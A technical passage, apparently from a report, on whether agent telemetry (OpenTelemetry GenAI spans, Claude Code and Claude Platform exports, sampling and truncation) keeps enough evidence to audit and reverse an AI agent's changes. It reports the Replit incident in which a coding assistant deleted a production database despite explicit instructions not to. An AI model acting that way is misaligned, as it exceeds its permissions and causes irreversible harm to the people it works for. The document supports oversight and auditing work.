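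*Instrumenting AI Agents*, a guide from the monitoring company Honeycomb, includes a complete set of rules for translating these spans. An operator adds the rules to the OpenTelemetry Collector, which applies them before the spans reach Honeycomb. As Honeycomb's *Instrumenting AI Agents* explains, Claude Code already sets several standard attributes, including the tool's name and the identifier of the tool call, but not the agent's name or the standard span names. The rules change the span names as follows:

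| Claude Code's span | Name after translation |
|---|---|
| `claude_code.interaction` | `invoke_agent Claude Code` |
| `claude_code.llm_request` | `chat` and the model's name |
| `claude_code.tool`, when it starts a subagent | `invoke_agent` and the type of subagent |
| `claude_code.tool`, for any other tool | `execute_tool` and the tool's name |
| `claude_code.tool.blocked_on_user` | Unchanged |
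| `claude_code.tool.execution` | Unchanged |

The result looks like a standard trace, but searching it as one can miss tool failures. If a tool fails, Claude Code sets the error status on the `claude_code.tool.execution` span. Its parent span, `claude_code.tool`, always ends with the status Unset. Honeycomb's rules give the parent span the standard `execute_tool` name but don't copy the error to it, although the same guide advises developers to pass a tool's error status up to the parent span. If the support agent ran on the Claude Agent SDK, the timed-out refund would appear as an `execute_tool` span without an error. A search for failed spans with names beginning `execute_tool` would find none of this agent's failures.

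The trace can also name the wrong agent. Claude Code can start subagents to work on parts of a task. The first rule sets the agent name on every span to "Claude Code", and a later rule replaces that name only on the span that starts a subagent, so the subagent's own tool calls keep the name "Claude Code". If a subagent deleted the 1,200 records, a search by agent name would attribute the deletion to the main agent. The investigator could still identify the subagent by following the parent identifiers, because the subagent's spans sit below the span that started it.

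Even the correct agent name wouldn't identify the person behind a request. In an application with many users, Claude Code's identity attributes describe the credential the application uses to call Anthropic. The developer has to attach each user's identity separately, and Anthropic shows how to do this for every request.

Honeycomb's rules also have to handle attributes with similar names but different meanings. Under the OpenTelemetry conventions, the input token count includes tokens read from or written to the provider's cache, a store of recently used text, but Claude Code's count excludes them. If a call uses 200 new tokens, reads 9,000 from the cache and writes 800 to it, simply renaming the attribute would give 200 input tokens. Honeycomb's rules add the three figures and report 10,000, or report 200 if either cache figure is missing.

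Mistakes like this are easy to overlook because Honeycomb's configuration sets the Collector to ignore errors in the rules, so a span can arrive only partly translated. Honeycomb also warns against a rule that fills in the operation name only where it is missing. Claude Code always sets its own value, so the rule never takes effect.

Honeycomb's translation rules leave out tool arguments and results. If the operator has switched on content recording, Claude Code puts results in an event attached to the tool's span, but the rules don't copy them to `gen_ai.tool.call.result`. The data might therefore be in the trace store, but a program that looks for the standard attribute wouldn't find it. The standard also has no equivalent of Claude Code's `claude_code.tool.blocked_on_user` span, which gives evidence of approval. That span remains after translation only because the rules don't change it.

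### Similar names and conformance checks

An attribute that starts with `gen_ai` doesn't necessarily have a standard OpenTelemetry name. Cloudflare's AI gateway can export OpenTelemetry spans, but it records the model provider under `gen_ai.model.provider` instead of the standard `gen_ai.provider.name`. It puts the model's reply in `gen_ai.completion_json` as JSON text. To find the support agent's updates, a repair program would have to extract each tool call from that text. It would then find only the requests for updates, with no record of whether they were executed.

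Data can also survive a conversion and still be hard to find. The tracing platform HoneyHive copies the standard tool attributes from spans that follow version 1.36 of the conventions, but it can't classify those spans as tool calls because it finds no attribute that gives the kind of span. Its Tool section shows a tool's name and call identifier only for spans classified as tool calls, so someone reading the trace on screen might conclude that the instrumentation hadn't recorded the name or identifier.

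Developers can catch some of these problems by testing instrumentation against the conventions. Weaver, a program from the OpenTelemetry project, checks the telemetry that instrumentation produces against the published definitions. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes an experiment in which a team of AI agents instrumented a framework for building AI applications. The agents inspected the framework, proposed a plan, wrote the code and used Weaver to check the telemetry it produced. Engineers reviewed the plan and the finished code.

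If this works well, fewer libraries might use outdated or invented attribute names, since keeping instrumentation up to date takes a lot of engineering time. The traces still wouldn't be sufficient for repairs, because a span can conform to the conventions without including arguments or prior state. The support agent's trace would also conform if it had perfect spans for 49 of the 50 tool calls and none for the bulk delete.

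### The Claude Platform export

Until recently, companies that used Claude Managed Agents, which Anthropic hosts on its own infrastructure, had few ways to get standard traces from them. LangChain's *Trace Claude Managed Agents* describes how LangSmith traced these agents in August 2026. Developers had to wrap Anthropic's client library in LangChain's code, and this worked only in TypeScript.

In October 2026, Anthropic added its own OpenTelemetry export as a public beta. It covers Managed Agents, the Messages API (the interface through which applications send conversations to Claude) and Anthropic's client libraries (Anthropic, *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform*, 2026). For the first two, an administrator enters a destination in Anthropic's web console. The client libraries export traces automatically. Traces can go to LangSmith, Langfuse, Arize, Datadog or any other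 tool that accepts data in OpenTelemetry's standard transfer format. In November, Anthropic added Databricks MLflow to the list (Daws, *Anthropic adds Databricks MLflow for native Claude traces*, 2026).

The traces follow the GenAI conventions, so they don't need Honeycomb's translation rules. They also give companies more detail about these remote agents, with a span for each turn, model call and tool use instead of one for the whole run.

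When the company's own application runs a tool, Anthropic's servers can record only the request they send and the result they receive. The company therefore still needs instrumentation in its application to show when the tool ran and what it contacted. Combining this instrumentation with Anthropic's server-side traces could produce two spans for the same model call. Claude Code handles this by storing a link between its own span and Anthropic's, but only when it connects to Anthropic directly.

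Anthropic presents the export as a way to decide how far to trust an agent, by reviewing its traces and giving it more access as it proves reliable. According to the announcement, the data for each step includes latency, token counts and identifiers.

Anthropic's own record of a managed agent's session might be more useful for a repair than the exported trace. *セッショントレーシング*, Anthropic's Japanese guide to monitoring these sessions, describes a timeline that includes the content of events and the details and result of each tool call. Developers can also download the underlying events. A company that needs to reverse changes would benefit from saving those events along with its traces.

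Anthropic exports more content from some of its other products. *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector* describes an export from Claude for Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook that includes prompts, tool inputs and outputs, and references to documents. Anthropic calls this a complete audit trail. A document reference would help someone find a spreadsheet an agent changed, but they would probably need an earlier version of the file to restore it.

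### Solozobov's comparison of six formats

Solozobov compared formats by asking what an investigator could reconstruct from an example of each. The six were AWS Bedrock Agents, LangSmith, Anthropic's tool-use messages, the OpenAI Agents SDK, OpenTelemetry's GenAI spans as exported by Google's Vertex Agent Engine, and the Model Context Protocol. For each one, the study assessed seven properties of an agent's decision:

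- The inputs to the decision.
- The policy basis, or the rule that applied to the action.
- The operator's identity.
- The authorisation, meaning the scope of what the agent had permission to do.
- The model's reasoning before it acted.
- The action itself, such as a tool call or a database write.
- The state after the action.

Each property received one of four grades. "Full" means the evidence was complete, and "partial" means it was incomplete or split up. "Absent" means the example had no record of the required type. "Opaque" means the evidence exists in principle but outsiders cannot inspect it.

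The Decision Trace Reconstructor, a program Solozobov had written earlier, assigned the grades. It converts a trace into fragments such as messages, tool calls and state changes. It sorts the fragments by time, or by position in the trace if there are no usable timestamps. It then groups them into decisions and checks whether each decision has the fragments that each property requires.

| Property | Bedrock | LangSmith | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenTelemetry | MCP |
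|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Partial |
| Policy basis | Full | Full | Absent | Full | Absent | Absent |
| Operator's identity | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Absent |
| Authorisation | Full | Full | Full | Full | Absent | Full |
| Reasoning | Opaque | Opaque | Opaque | Opaque | Opaque | Opaque |
| Action | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
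| State after the action | Full | Absent | Full | Full | Absent | Partial |
| Completeness score | 85.7% | 71.4% | 71.4% | 85.7% | 42.9% | 42.9% |

The scores are consistent with giving one point for a full grade, half a point for a partial grade and zero for the other two grades, then dividing the total by seven. OpenTelemetry, with three full grades, therefore gets the same score as MCP, with two full and two partial grades, even though their strengths differ. An investigator who needs the state after an action would find some evidence of it in the MCP example but none in the OpenTelemetry example.

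The action was the only property with a full grade in all six formats. The state after the action had a full grade in only three. The seven properties don't include the state before the action, so a format could score 100% even if a company couldn't restore anything from its traces.

Solozobov uses the term "container fallacy" for the assumption that anyone who has a trace can reconstruct what matters from it. The results are consistent with this being a fallacy, since all six formats produce traces but the traces differ in what they contain. Solozobov attributes OpenTelemetry's low score to conventions that don't require evidence of policy, authorisation or the resulting state, and the conventions' attribute list has matching gaps.

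The table is weak evidence about the formats because each column comes from a single example, written by hand to demonstrate the reconstruction program. The identifiers, times and tool arguments in these examples are placeholders. Bedrock has a full grade for policy because its example includes a guardrail step that names a policy, "refund-policy-v3". Without that step, the grade would have been "absent".

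The grades for the state after the action may have the same weakness. LangSmith's grade is "absent" and Anthropic's is "full", although a LangSmith run has a field for a tool's output, much as Anthropic's messages have a block for a tool's result. The difference could easily come from the examples, or from the pattern the program uses to recognise a change of state. A "full" grade also doesn't mean that anyone compared the record with the system the agent changed.

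Solozobov designed the list of properties and the program, and was the only annotator. Other people can use the published files to check that the table follows from the program's output, but not whether a second person would agree with the grades. The study included Solozobov's own trace format for comparison, as an example of a complete record. It scored 85.7%, the same as Bedrock and OpenAI.

Solozobov acknowledges these limits and doesn't use the scores to rank the vendors. Solozobov also promises a larger study with two annotators and 20 to 50 real traces for each format. Real traces could score higher than the examples if companies add their own attributes, or lower if they remove sensitive content.

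The study also applied the seven properties to a real incident. In July 2025, a coding assistant on the software development platform Replit deleted a production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. Without Replit's internal traces, Solozobov rebuilt the sequence from a public incident record kept by the OECD. The reconstruction has four fragments: the user's prompt, the model's hidden reasoning, a tool call with a `DROP DATABASE` command, and the deletion. Their order follows the public record, but their times are placeholders.

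This reconstruction scored 42.9%. The action and the operator's identity were graded as full, the inputs and the state after the action as partial, and the policy and authorisation as absent. These grades describe what an outsider can learn from the public record, and Replit's own systems may have held much more. Even a full record of the action would be of limited use for a repair, because the command names the database but contains none of its data.

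## Missing and shortened arguments and results

To reverse a tool call, a company usually needs the call's arguments, which OpenTelemetry records only if the company opts in. Even then, several programs between the tool and the trace store may shorten a long value. Short arguments, like those of the support agent's ten updates, are normally recorded in full. The bulk delete's arguments are much more likely to be shortened because they grow with the number of records it deletes.

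### Three options for content

Content here means the model's instructions, the messages it receives and its output, including tool calls and their results. OpenTelemetry advises against capturing it by default because it is often large and may be sensitive. Storing it can be expensive or break privacy rules, and the people who may read operational data aren't always allowed to read customers' data. Developers have three options:

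- Record no content, which is the default.
- Record content on the spans, as attributes. OpenTelemetry recommends this when the volume is manageable and the trace store meets any privacy rules that apply, for example in a test environment.
- Store content somewhere else and put a reference to it on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this in production when volume or privacy is a concern, since the separate storage can have its own access controls.

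A company could easily follow only half of this advice by recording content on spans during testing and turning it off in production. It would then have full arguments for the test runs but none for the runs that changed real customer records.

### How the upload hook works

For external storage, OpenTelemetry describes a hook, which is a function that the company supplies and the instrumentation calls at a set point. The steps around one model call are:

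1. The program sends its request to the model and receives the reply.
2. The instrumentation passes the hook the instructions, the input and output messages, and the span.
3. The hook uploads the content, either immediately or in the background, and can add a reference to the span. It can also edit the messages, for example to remove a customer's name.
4. If the operator has also chosen to record messages on the span, the instrumentation does so now and includes the hook's edits.

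The hook should work whether or not the operator has opted in to recording content on spans. It should also run regardless of the sampling decision, so the content of a run can survive even if the company doesn't keep its trace. In that case, no stored span would refer to the content, so the hook needs to save the trace identifier, the tool call identifier and the time with each upload.

The hook's timing helps with reversal because the model's output contains the bulk delete request, so the hook would normally receive all 1,200 identifiers before the tool runs. If the hook finishes uploading before it returns, the company has the complete list before it loses any records. A background upload might still be pending when the program crashes. The tool's result reaches the hook only with the next model call, so the archive won't include it if the run ends straight after the deletion. Like Anthropic's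 message history, this archive contains requests for tool calls but no direct evidence that the tools ran.

Support for the hook is optional. NewReleases' *opentelemetry-util-genai 0.1b0*, a release notice for a Python package, lists a hook that follows version 1.37 of the conventions and comes with an uploader for several kinds of storage. Developers who use other languages may have to write their own.

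The reference still seems to have no standard form. OpenTelemetry's April 2026 text has only a "TODO" where the common approach should be, and the conventions' new repository had no official release in August. One library could therefore record a full web address and another only a file name. A repair program would have to handle both, and references might stop working if the company moved its files.

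OpenTelemetry also allows companies to upload content later, for example from the Collector. This requires no hook, but the Collector can upload only what it receives, so if the application has already shortened a value, the external copy will be shortened too.

### Defaults in different products

Most of Anthropic's exports leave content out unless an operator asks for it. Anthropic's *Monitoring* explains that tracing in Claude Code is off by default, and that turning it on still leaves out prompts, tool arguments and results. The newer Claude Platform export defaults to "Metadata only" and offers "Full content" as an option, according to *Claude OpenTelemetry Tracing Is in Beta* (2026), a guide for web agencies by Digital Matters. Digital Matters advises agencies to leave full content off until the client has agreed in writing to send prompts and responses to the tracing vendor. In current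 versions of Claude Desktop, Anthropic also leaves prompts, responses and tool inputs out of the data from Cowork, its desktop agent.

The export from Claude for Microsoft 365, which includes prompts and tool inputs and outputs, is an exception. Anthropic filters sensitive attributes out of the data it receives, but not out of the data the add-in sends to a customer's own collector.

Tools built mainly to let developers read prompts and outputs tend to record them by default. The OpenAI Agents SDK, LangSmith and Langfuse have generally done so, with settings to hide or mask the content.

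| Product | Content recorded by default | How an operator changes this |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | None | Separate settings for prompts, responses, tool details and tool content |
| Claude Platform export | None ("Metadata only") | "Full content" in the export settings |
| Cowork | No prompts, responses or tool inputs | A policy on each device |
| Claude for Microsoft 365, with the customer's own collector | Prompts, tool inputs and outputs | Filtering in the collector |
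| Docker Agent | No prompts or responses | `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_MESSAGE_CONTENT` |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Inputs and outputs of model and tool calls | `trace_include_sensitive_data` |
| LangSmith | Inputs and outputs | Settings that hide either |
| Langfuse | Inputs and outputs | A masking function |

The setting that Docker lists for its agent comes from OpenTelemetry's libraries. It covers prompt and response messages, which normally include the arguments the model wrote. Whether it also adds arguments to the tool's own span can depend on the library, so it would be wise for a company to run a harmless update and check what the span contains. OpenClaw, an agent program that people run themselves, also exports no tool inputs or outputs by default.

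A product can record content by default and still miss some calls. LangChain says its wrapper for Claude Managed Agents traces only a session's top-level events, so the trace omits subagents' tool calls and their arguments. Langfuse says the spans it receives depend on the application's filtering rules. Spans from a database library may appear only if the operator exports everything or writes a permissive filter. If the support agent's update tool sent an SQL command, that command might have been on one of the missing spans.

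The Claude Platform export has a similar gap. Anthropic's servers can't record a company's own tools as they run, and according to Digital Matters, Anthropic's client libraries record them only when the libraries' "tool runner" executes them. If the support agent's developers wrote their own loop to run tools, the export would have no span for the deletion itself.

### What opting in can still miss

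Claude Code has separate settings for recording different kinds of content. `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` adds the user's prompts. `OTEL_LOG_ASSISTANT_RESPONSES` adds the text of the model's responses and, if unset, follows the setting for prompts. `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` adds arguments such as file paths and commands. `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT` adds an event with a tool's input and output to that tool's span. `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` adds the complete requests to the model and its responses.

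Anthropic lists several exceptions to what the tool content setting covers. The setting is enough by itself for Claude Code's Read tool and for Bash, which runs commands, but the Edit and Write tools, which change files, also need the tool details setting. An operator who turned on only tool content would get a copy of text files the agent read, but nothing for the files it edited with those tools. Tools that use the Model Context Protocol, such as the support agent's update tool in the earlier example, have produced this event only since version 2.1.283.

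Claude Code also writes the content event only when a call returns successfully. If the support agent ran on the Claude Agent SDK, the timed-out refund would have no content event. The tool details setting could help because it replaces the short error category on the execution span with the full error message, which might include the payment provider's reference number.

A developer who writes the instrumentation by hand can avoid this problem. The sample code in Honeycomb's *Instrumenting AI Agents for the Agent Timeline* adds the arguments to the span before running the tool and the result afterwards, so the arguments are recorded even if the call fails.

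A less obvious weakness of the same sample is that it can record a successful update as an error. It converts the result to JSON, a text format for structured data, inside the block of code that catches the tool's errors. Python's standard converter can't handle some common values, including dates, so if an update succeeded and returned a date, the conversion would fail and the span would show an error. The code also passes the error on to the agent, which might then try the update again. Moving the conversion out of that block and catching its errors separately would prevent this.

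### Redaction that keeps a change findable

Honeycomb suggests three ways to protect sensitive prompts and responses: redact them in the application, remove them in the Collector, or capture them only outside production. All three can make a trace useless for repairs. If a rule replaces every customer identifier with "[REDACTED]", the trace no longer shows which 1,200 identifiers the agent passed to the bulk delete.

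A company could instead replace each identifier with a code and keep the table linking codes to identifiers in a more restricted system. Or it could replace each identifier with a hash, a fixed-length value that a program calculates from the original and that is hard to reverse. OpenClaw already records request identifiers only as hashes. If a company did the same with customer identifiers, it could identify the customers in a trace by hashing every identifier in a database backup and looking for matches.

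This works only for finding the targets. A hash of an old address can confirm that a candidate address is correct, but it can't supply the address if the company has no other copy.

### Size limits between the tool and the trace store

Even if the company records arguments in full and doesn't redact them, a large value still has to pass through several programs, each with its own limits.

| Stage | Limit | What happens to a larger value | Mark in the trace |
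|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 61,440 units of text per value by default | Claude Code cuts it | A marker, the original length and a flag |
| OpenTelemetry SDK, length of a value | None by default, but operators can set one | The SDK cuts it | None |
| OpenTelemetry SDK, number of attributes | Usually 128 per span | The SDK drops the extra attributes | A count of dropped attributes |
| gRPC transport | Usually 4 MiB per message | The receiver rejects the whole message | None |
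| Trace store | Varies, with some stores allowing 64 KB per value | Depends on the store | Depends on the store |

Claude Code limits the size of individual values, such as tool content, model responses and complete requests. Anthropic set the limit slightly below 64 KB because some trace stores cap values at that size. An operator can raise it if the store accepts larger values.

The OpenTelemetry SDK (software development kit), the library that holds spans and sends them out of the application, can also limit the length of values. If Claude Code cut a value to 61,440 units and put a truncation marker at the end, an SDK limit of 10,000 would remove the marker. Claude Code avoids this by using the lower of the two limits, so the marker still fits. Newer versions also put the original length and a flag in separate attributes, which a later cut to the value wouldn't affect.

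These marks show only where Claude Code itself shortened the data. The bulk delete's list of identifiers is short enough that Claude Code would pass it on whole and unmarked. If the trace store then cut the list to a few thousand characters, the investigator would see no mark from Claude Code showing the loss.

Programs can also measure length differently. Claude Code counts UTF-16 code units, and an ordinary Japanese character is one unit. The same character takes three bytes in UTF-8, the encoding most systems use to send text. A Japanese document of 61,440 characters would therefore fit within Claude Code's limit but take up about 184,000 bytes. That is nearly three times what a store with a 64 KB limit would accept.

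The limit on the number of attributes affects libraries that spread a list or conversation over many attributes. If a library used one attribute for each deleted record, the trace would keep at most 128 of the 1,200 identifiers. OpenTelemetry's transfer format has a field for the number of dropped attributes, but not for their names or contents.

A large value in one span can cause other spans to be lost during transport. OpenTelemetry's libraries usually send spans in batches of up to 512. A full batch reaches gRPC's usual limit of 4,194,304 bytes if its spans average 8,192 bytes. The receiver then rejects the whole message, including any small spans for the ten updates. The application may log an error, but nothing in the trace store shows that a batch is missing.

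Recording whole conversations makes this more likely because the program resends earlier messages with each model call. If 30 model calls followed the bulk delete, their spans would include another 30 copies of the list, or about 1.4 million characters. These copies are unreliable backups because truncation normally keeps the beginning of a value, so in a long conversation it removes the most recent tool calls first.

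An operator can get around Claude Code's truncation limit by having it write requests and responses in full to files, with a `body_ref` value in the trace data that points to each file. The files are on the disk of the machine that ran the agent, so the company has to copy them somewhere safe before anyone deletes them or replaces the machine. They also contain the entire conversation, including the prompts, arguments and results that the other settings would reveal.

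### The bulk delete at a limit of 4,096 characters

Suppose that the instrumentation records the bulk delete's identifiers as a JSON list:

```
["7d0c2f4e-58b1-4a6f-9e37-c1b2a4d80e65","e19a63d0-...", ...]
```

Each identifier takes up 38 characters, including its two quotation marks. With 1,199 commas and two square brackets, the complete list has 46,801 characters.

Suppose one of the later stages cuts every value to 4,096 characters, a limit chosen for illustration. The opening bracket takes up one character, and each identifier takes up 39, including its quotation marks and comma. Since 1 + (105 × 39) = 4,096, the shortened value contains exactly 105 identifiers, the last followed by a comma. The other 1,095, more than 91% of the list, are gone.

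Small differences in formatting change what the cut leaves. Honeycomb's sample code uses Python's standard JSON converter, which puts a space after each comma. With these spaces, the full list has 48,000 characters, and the cut leaves 102 whole identifiers and the first 14 characters of another.

In both cases the remaining text is not valid JSON, because it has no closing bracket. A standard JSON parser rejects the entire text, so a repair program that relied on one would get no identifiers, although a person could read more than a hundred of them. A developer could write a more tolerant parser, but it would have to discard an incomplete last item. Otherwise, if the cut shortened customer number 48213 to 482, the program could write old data over a different customer's record.

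Shortened data can be worse when it is still valid JSON. OpenTelemetry permits instrumentation to shorten parts of a message while preserving the JSON structure. If a library kept only the first 105 items of a list and closed the bracket, the repair program would read the list without an error, restore only those 105 records and report success.

### Item counts, checksums and smaller pieces

An item count can reveal the loss if the instrumentation calculates it before any cut and stores it in a separate attribute. An investigator who finds a count of 1,200 beside a list of 105 knows that 1,095 items are missing. The tool's result may include a similar count, such as `{"deleted": 1200}`, if the company records results. This count is slightly less reliable because if 12 of the 1,200 identifiers didn't match any record, the tool might report only 1,188 deletions.

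A count doesn't detect changes to the items themselves. If a redaction rule replaced all 1,200 identifiers with the same word, the count would still match. A checksum would detect this. It is a short value calculated from the full text, often a 64-character hash, and almost any change to the text produces a different one. Like the count, it has to come from the original value, because if the instrumentation calculated it after the cut, it would match the shortened list.

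A checksum can also help confirm a reconstruction. Suppose the company compares its database with the previous night's backup and finds 1,200 records missing. If the checksum of the missing records' identifiers matches the one in the trace, the company has the right list. This works only if both lists have the same order and formatting, so the instrumentation should sort the identifiers before calculating the checksum.

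A count or checksum cannot recover the missing identifiers, so it is better to avoid truncating the list. The instrumentation could split the identifiers across twelve events, with 100 in each. Each list would have 3,901 characters, within the example's limit, and labels such as "3 of 12" would show if an event was missing.

The company could also record the identifiers as an array of strings in a custom attribute. The SDK applies its length limit to each string in an array separately, so 1,200 strings of 36 characters would pass a limit of 4,096 intact. A trace store might still convert the array to a single string and shorten it, so the company would need to test the whole route from the SDK to the store with a list at least as long as the largest one its agent can send.

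## Sampling of agent runs

Sampling keeps only some traces, so it can remove an entire agent run from the record. Shortening a tool call's arguments loses less, because the trace still shows that the call happened. Companies sample mostly to save money. Mann (2026) warns in *Your AI agents are generating data you can't afford to monitor* that the growth in data from AI agents could overwhelm budgets and infrastructure.

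OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* justifies the practice on the grounds that a small group can accurately represent a larger one. In a busy system, 1% of traces or fewer often represent the rest very accurately. Such a sample, like Dapper's, is good enough for debugging but not for reversing changes.

### Head sampling

In head sampling, the program that starts a trace decides whether to keep it before any of the work happens. Based on OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK*, the steps for the invented support agent would be:

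1. A request arrives, and the SDK generates a random identifier for the new trace.
2. The SDK calls a sampler, the function that makes the decision. It passes on the trace identifier, the root span's name and kind, and any attributes that the instrumentation has already set.
3. The sampler reads the last 14 digits of the identifier as a number and compares it with a threshold. To keep 10% of traces, it sets the threshold at 90% of the range.
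4. If the number is below the threshold, the sampler drops the span, and the SDK discards its attributes and events.
5. The program sends the trace identifier and a "sampled" flag with its requests to other services.

W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a web standard, defines the format for the last step and includes this example:

```
traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-00
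```

The four parts are the version of the format, the trace identifier, the caller's span identifier and the flags. The final `00` means the caller didn't sample the trace, and `01` would mean it did. The last 14 hexadecimal digits of this trace identifier are `ce929d0e0e4736`. The threshold for a 10% rate is about `e6666666666666`, which is higher, so the sampler drops the trace. At a 20% rate the threshold would be about `cccccccccccccc`, and the sampler would keep it.

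This comparison comes from a newer sampler that is still in development. OpenTelemetry never specified the exact calculation for the older sampler, so libraries in two programming languages can choose different traces at the same sampling rate. OpenTelemetry recommends making the sampling decision only at the root and having the other services follow the flag.

Suppose the support agent updates customer records through an MCP server, and the server receives a trace flag of `00` (not sampled). By default, an OpenTelemetry sampler follows the caller's decision, so the server drops its span too. The trace store then has no record of the update from either the agent or the server.

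The server doesn't have to follow the flag, which W3C describes as a recommendation, partly because the caller may have a bug. If the operator sets the server's sampler to keep spans whose caller wasn't sampled, the server will record all ten updates and the bulk delete even when the agent's own trace wasn't kept. Those spans will refer to a parent that isn't in the store, but they will still share a trace identifier, so an investigator can group the changes from one run. It therefore makes sense to turn sampling off on a server that writes to important data.

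OpenTelemetry's default is to keep every trace, so head sampling loses runs only if somebody turns it on. Many companies probably do. Uptrace's *OpenTelemetry Sampling*, a guide from a monitoring company, recommends that most applications start by sampling a fixed percentage, and gives the settings for 10%:

```
OTEL_TRACES_SAMPLER=parentbased_traceidratio
OTEL_TRACES_SAMPLER_ARG=0.1
```

An agent can inherit these settings without anyone considering whether they suit it. If developers add the support agent to a web application that already uses them, the application will discard about 90% of the agent's traces.

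### Twenty faulty runs at a rate of 10%

Suppose a mistaken instruction affected 20 runs, and the company keeps each run's trace with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. The chance of losing all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the chance of keeping at least one is about 88%, which may well be enough for debugging.

To reverse the changes, the company needs all 20 traces. The chance of keeping them all is 0.1^20, or 10^-20.

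| Share of runs kept | Chance of keeping at least one of the 20 | Chance of keeping all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 10^-40 |
| 10% | 88% | 10^-20 |
| 50% | Over 99.99% | About 1 in a million |
| 90% | Almost certain | 12% |
| 99% | Almost certain | 82% |
| 100% | Certain | Certain |

The company would have to keep about 99.7% of its runs to have a 95% chance of keeping all 20, so sampling would save almost nothing.

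At a 10% sampling rate, the company would keep traces of two of the 20 faulty runs on average. It could multiply by ten to estimate that about 20 runs were faulty, but it wouldn't know which ones. *What OpenTelemetry can and cannot tell you about your AI agents*, a report by the risk-management software company Kovrr, similarly notes that the discarded traces may include the record of who authorised a privileged action, which an audit would need.

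A run that waits for a person's approval and continues under a new trace is less likely to be kept in full than a run with a single trace. The sampler selects each trace independently, so at a 10% sampling rate the chance of keeping both parts is 1%.

Later stages of the pipeline can't recover a discarded trace or change the sampling probability that an earlier stage used, so OpenTelemetry's *TraceState* prohibits later samplers from lowering the threshold recorded on a span. The recorded threshold shows an investigator that the company was sampling and at what rate.

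### Tail sampling

In tail sampling, applications send all their spans to the Collector, which then selects the traces to keep. OpenTelemetry's *Tail Sampling Processor* (2026) documents the Collector component that holds spans in memory, grouped by trace identifier, until a waiting time ends, and then applies the operator's rules. A rule can select traces that contain an error, took longer than a set time or have a certain attribute value, or it can select a random percentage.

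The processor keeps a trace if at least one rule selects it and no "drop" rule matches it. It discards all other traces.

Grafana's *otelcol.processor.tail_sampling*, which documents a version of the processor based on release 0.158.0, lists the same main defaults as OpenTelemetry's own page for release 0.152.0:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Waiting time | 30 seconds from the first span |
| Number of traces in memory | 50,000 |
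| When the memory is full | Remove the oldest trace |
| Cache of decisions on traces no longer in memory | Off |
| Maximum size of a trace | None |

There are no default rules, so operators often start from examples. *Tail sampling*, from the monitoring company SigNoz, shows a rule that keeps traces with errors and shortens the wait before deciding which traces to keep to 10 seconds. MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* suggests keeping traces that contain errors, are slow or involve rare operations, plus a random share of the rest.

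These rules can miss a wrong deletion. Suppose that in another run, the support agent deletes 1,200 records in 0.4 seconds and finishes its task in eight. The database did what the agent asked, so there is no error, and eight seconds may be normal for an agent. If the company doesn't treat deletion as a rare operation, only the random rule can keep the trace, and since it keeps 10% of traces, there is a 90% chance of losing this one. The Collector would have kept the trace if the deletion had failed and changed nothing.

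A drop rule can also override a rule meant to protect important traces. By default, a drop rule takes priority wherever it appears in the list, although MLflow describes the list as one in which the first match decides. If a company drops all traces from a test account and an agent uses that account to change real data, the Collector will discard the evidence whatever the other rules are.

### A 40-minute run and a 30-second wait

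The support agent's original run lasted 40 minutes, but by default the Collector decides within about the first minute whether to keep the trace. OpenTelemetry's libraries send each span after its operation ends, so the Collector might receive the first model call's span after ten seconds and apply its rules 30 seconds later. By then the agent may only have looked up a customer or two. The trace is still short and contains no errors, so the Collector discards it.

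How the Collector treats spans from the remaining 39 minutes depends on how busy it is. It stores each decision until 50,000 newer traces have arrived. If it handles only this agent, at 1,000 runs a month, that would take 50 months, so it discards every later span from the run, including the updates, the bulk delete and the refund. The refund's error would have matched the rule for errors, but late spans do not influence the decision, as OpenTelemetry confirms.

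A busy Collector drops traces from memory sooner. If it receives 100 new traces a second, 50,000 traces arrive in a little over eight minutes. The Collector then treats the support agent's next span as the start of a new trace, waits another 30 seconds and makes a new decision. Over 40 minutes, it might make about five decisions on the same run. If the refund fails during one of those waits, the Collector keeps that part of the run and may discard the rest.

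A rule that keeps slow traces can produce a more misleading result. The processor measures a trace's duration from the earliest start to the latest end among the spans it has. The root span covers the full 40 minutes and arrives last. If it arrives during a wait, or after the Collector no longer stores its previous decision, the span's duration matches the rule and the Collector keeps it. The trace store would then show a run with the correct start and end times but most of its tool calls missing.

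The operator can fix this by setting a waiting time longer than the longest run, but the Collector must also have room for every trace that arrives in that time. At 100 traces a second, a 40-minute wait requires room for 240,000 traces, almost five times the default. At MLflow's example size of 20 KB per trace, these would take up 4.8 GB of memory, and agent traces may be much larger. A separate setting makes the Collector decide soon after the root span arrives, which frees memory when short runs finish.

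A separate Collector for agents would be simpler, since the default capacity is ample for 1,000 runs a month. But the longer wait means a crash would lose more spans. If the company uses several Collectors, it also has to send all the spans from a trace to the same Collector. Otherwise, each Collector decides separately whether to keep the spans it receives.

Size limits can also be a problem for agent runs. An operator can set the processor to drop any trace above a certain size to protect its memory. A run that deletes 1,200 records and lists them all in its trace is more likely to exceed the limit than a run that changes one record.

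### Keeping every run that writes

A company could instead keep every run in which the agent used a tool that changes something. With tail sampling, the rule might look like this:

```
policies:
  - name: keep-writes
    type: string_attribute
    string_attribute:
      key: gen_ai.tool.name
      values: [update_customer, delete_customers, refund_payment]
```

This rule works well for the support agent if the Collector waits until the run ends. Any one of the agent's 12 calls that change something makes the Collector keep the whole trace, including the 38 calls that only read data. Some of those reads may be useful, because a lookup before an update can contain the customer's old status.

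The list of tools needs maintenance. If a developer adds a tool called `merge_customers` and forgets to update the rule, the Collector will discard the traces of successful merges without warning. A safer rule would list the tools that only read data and keep every run that uses any other tool. The Collector would then keep runs that use a new tool by default, though it would store some traces unnecessarily.

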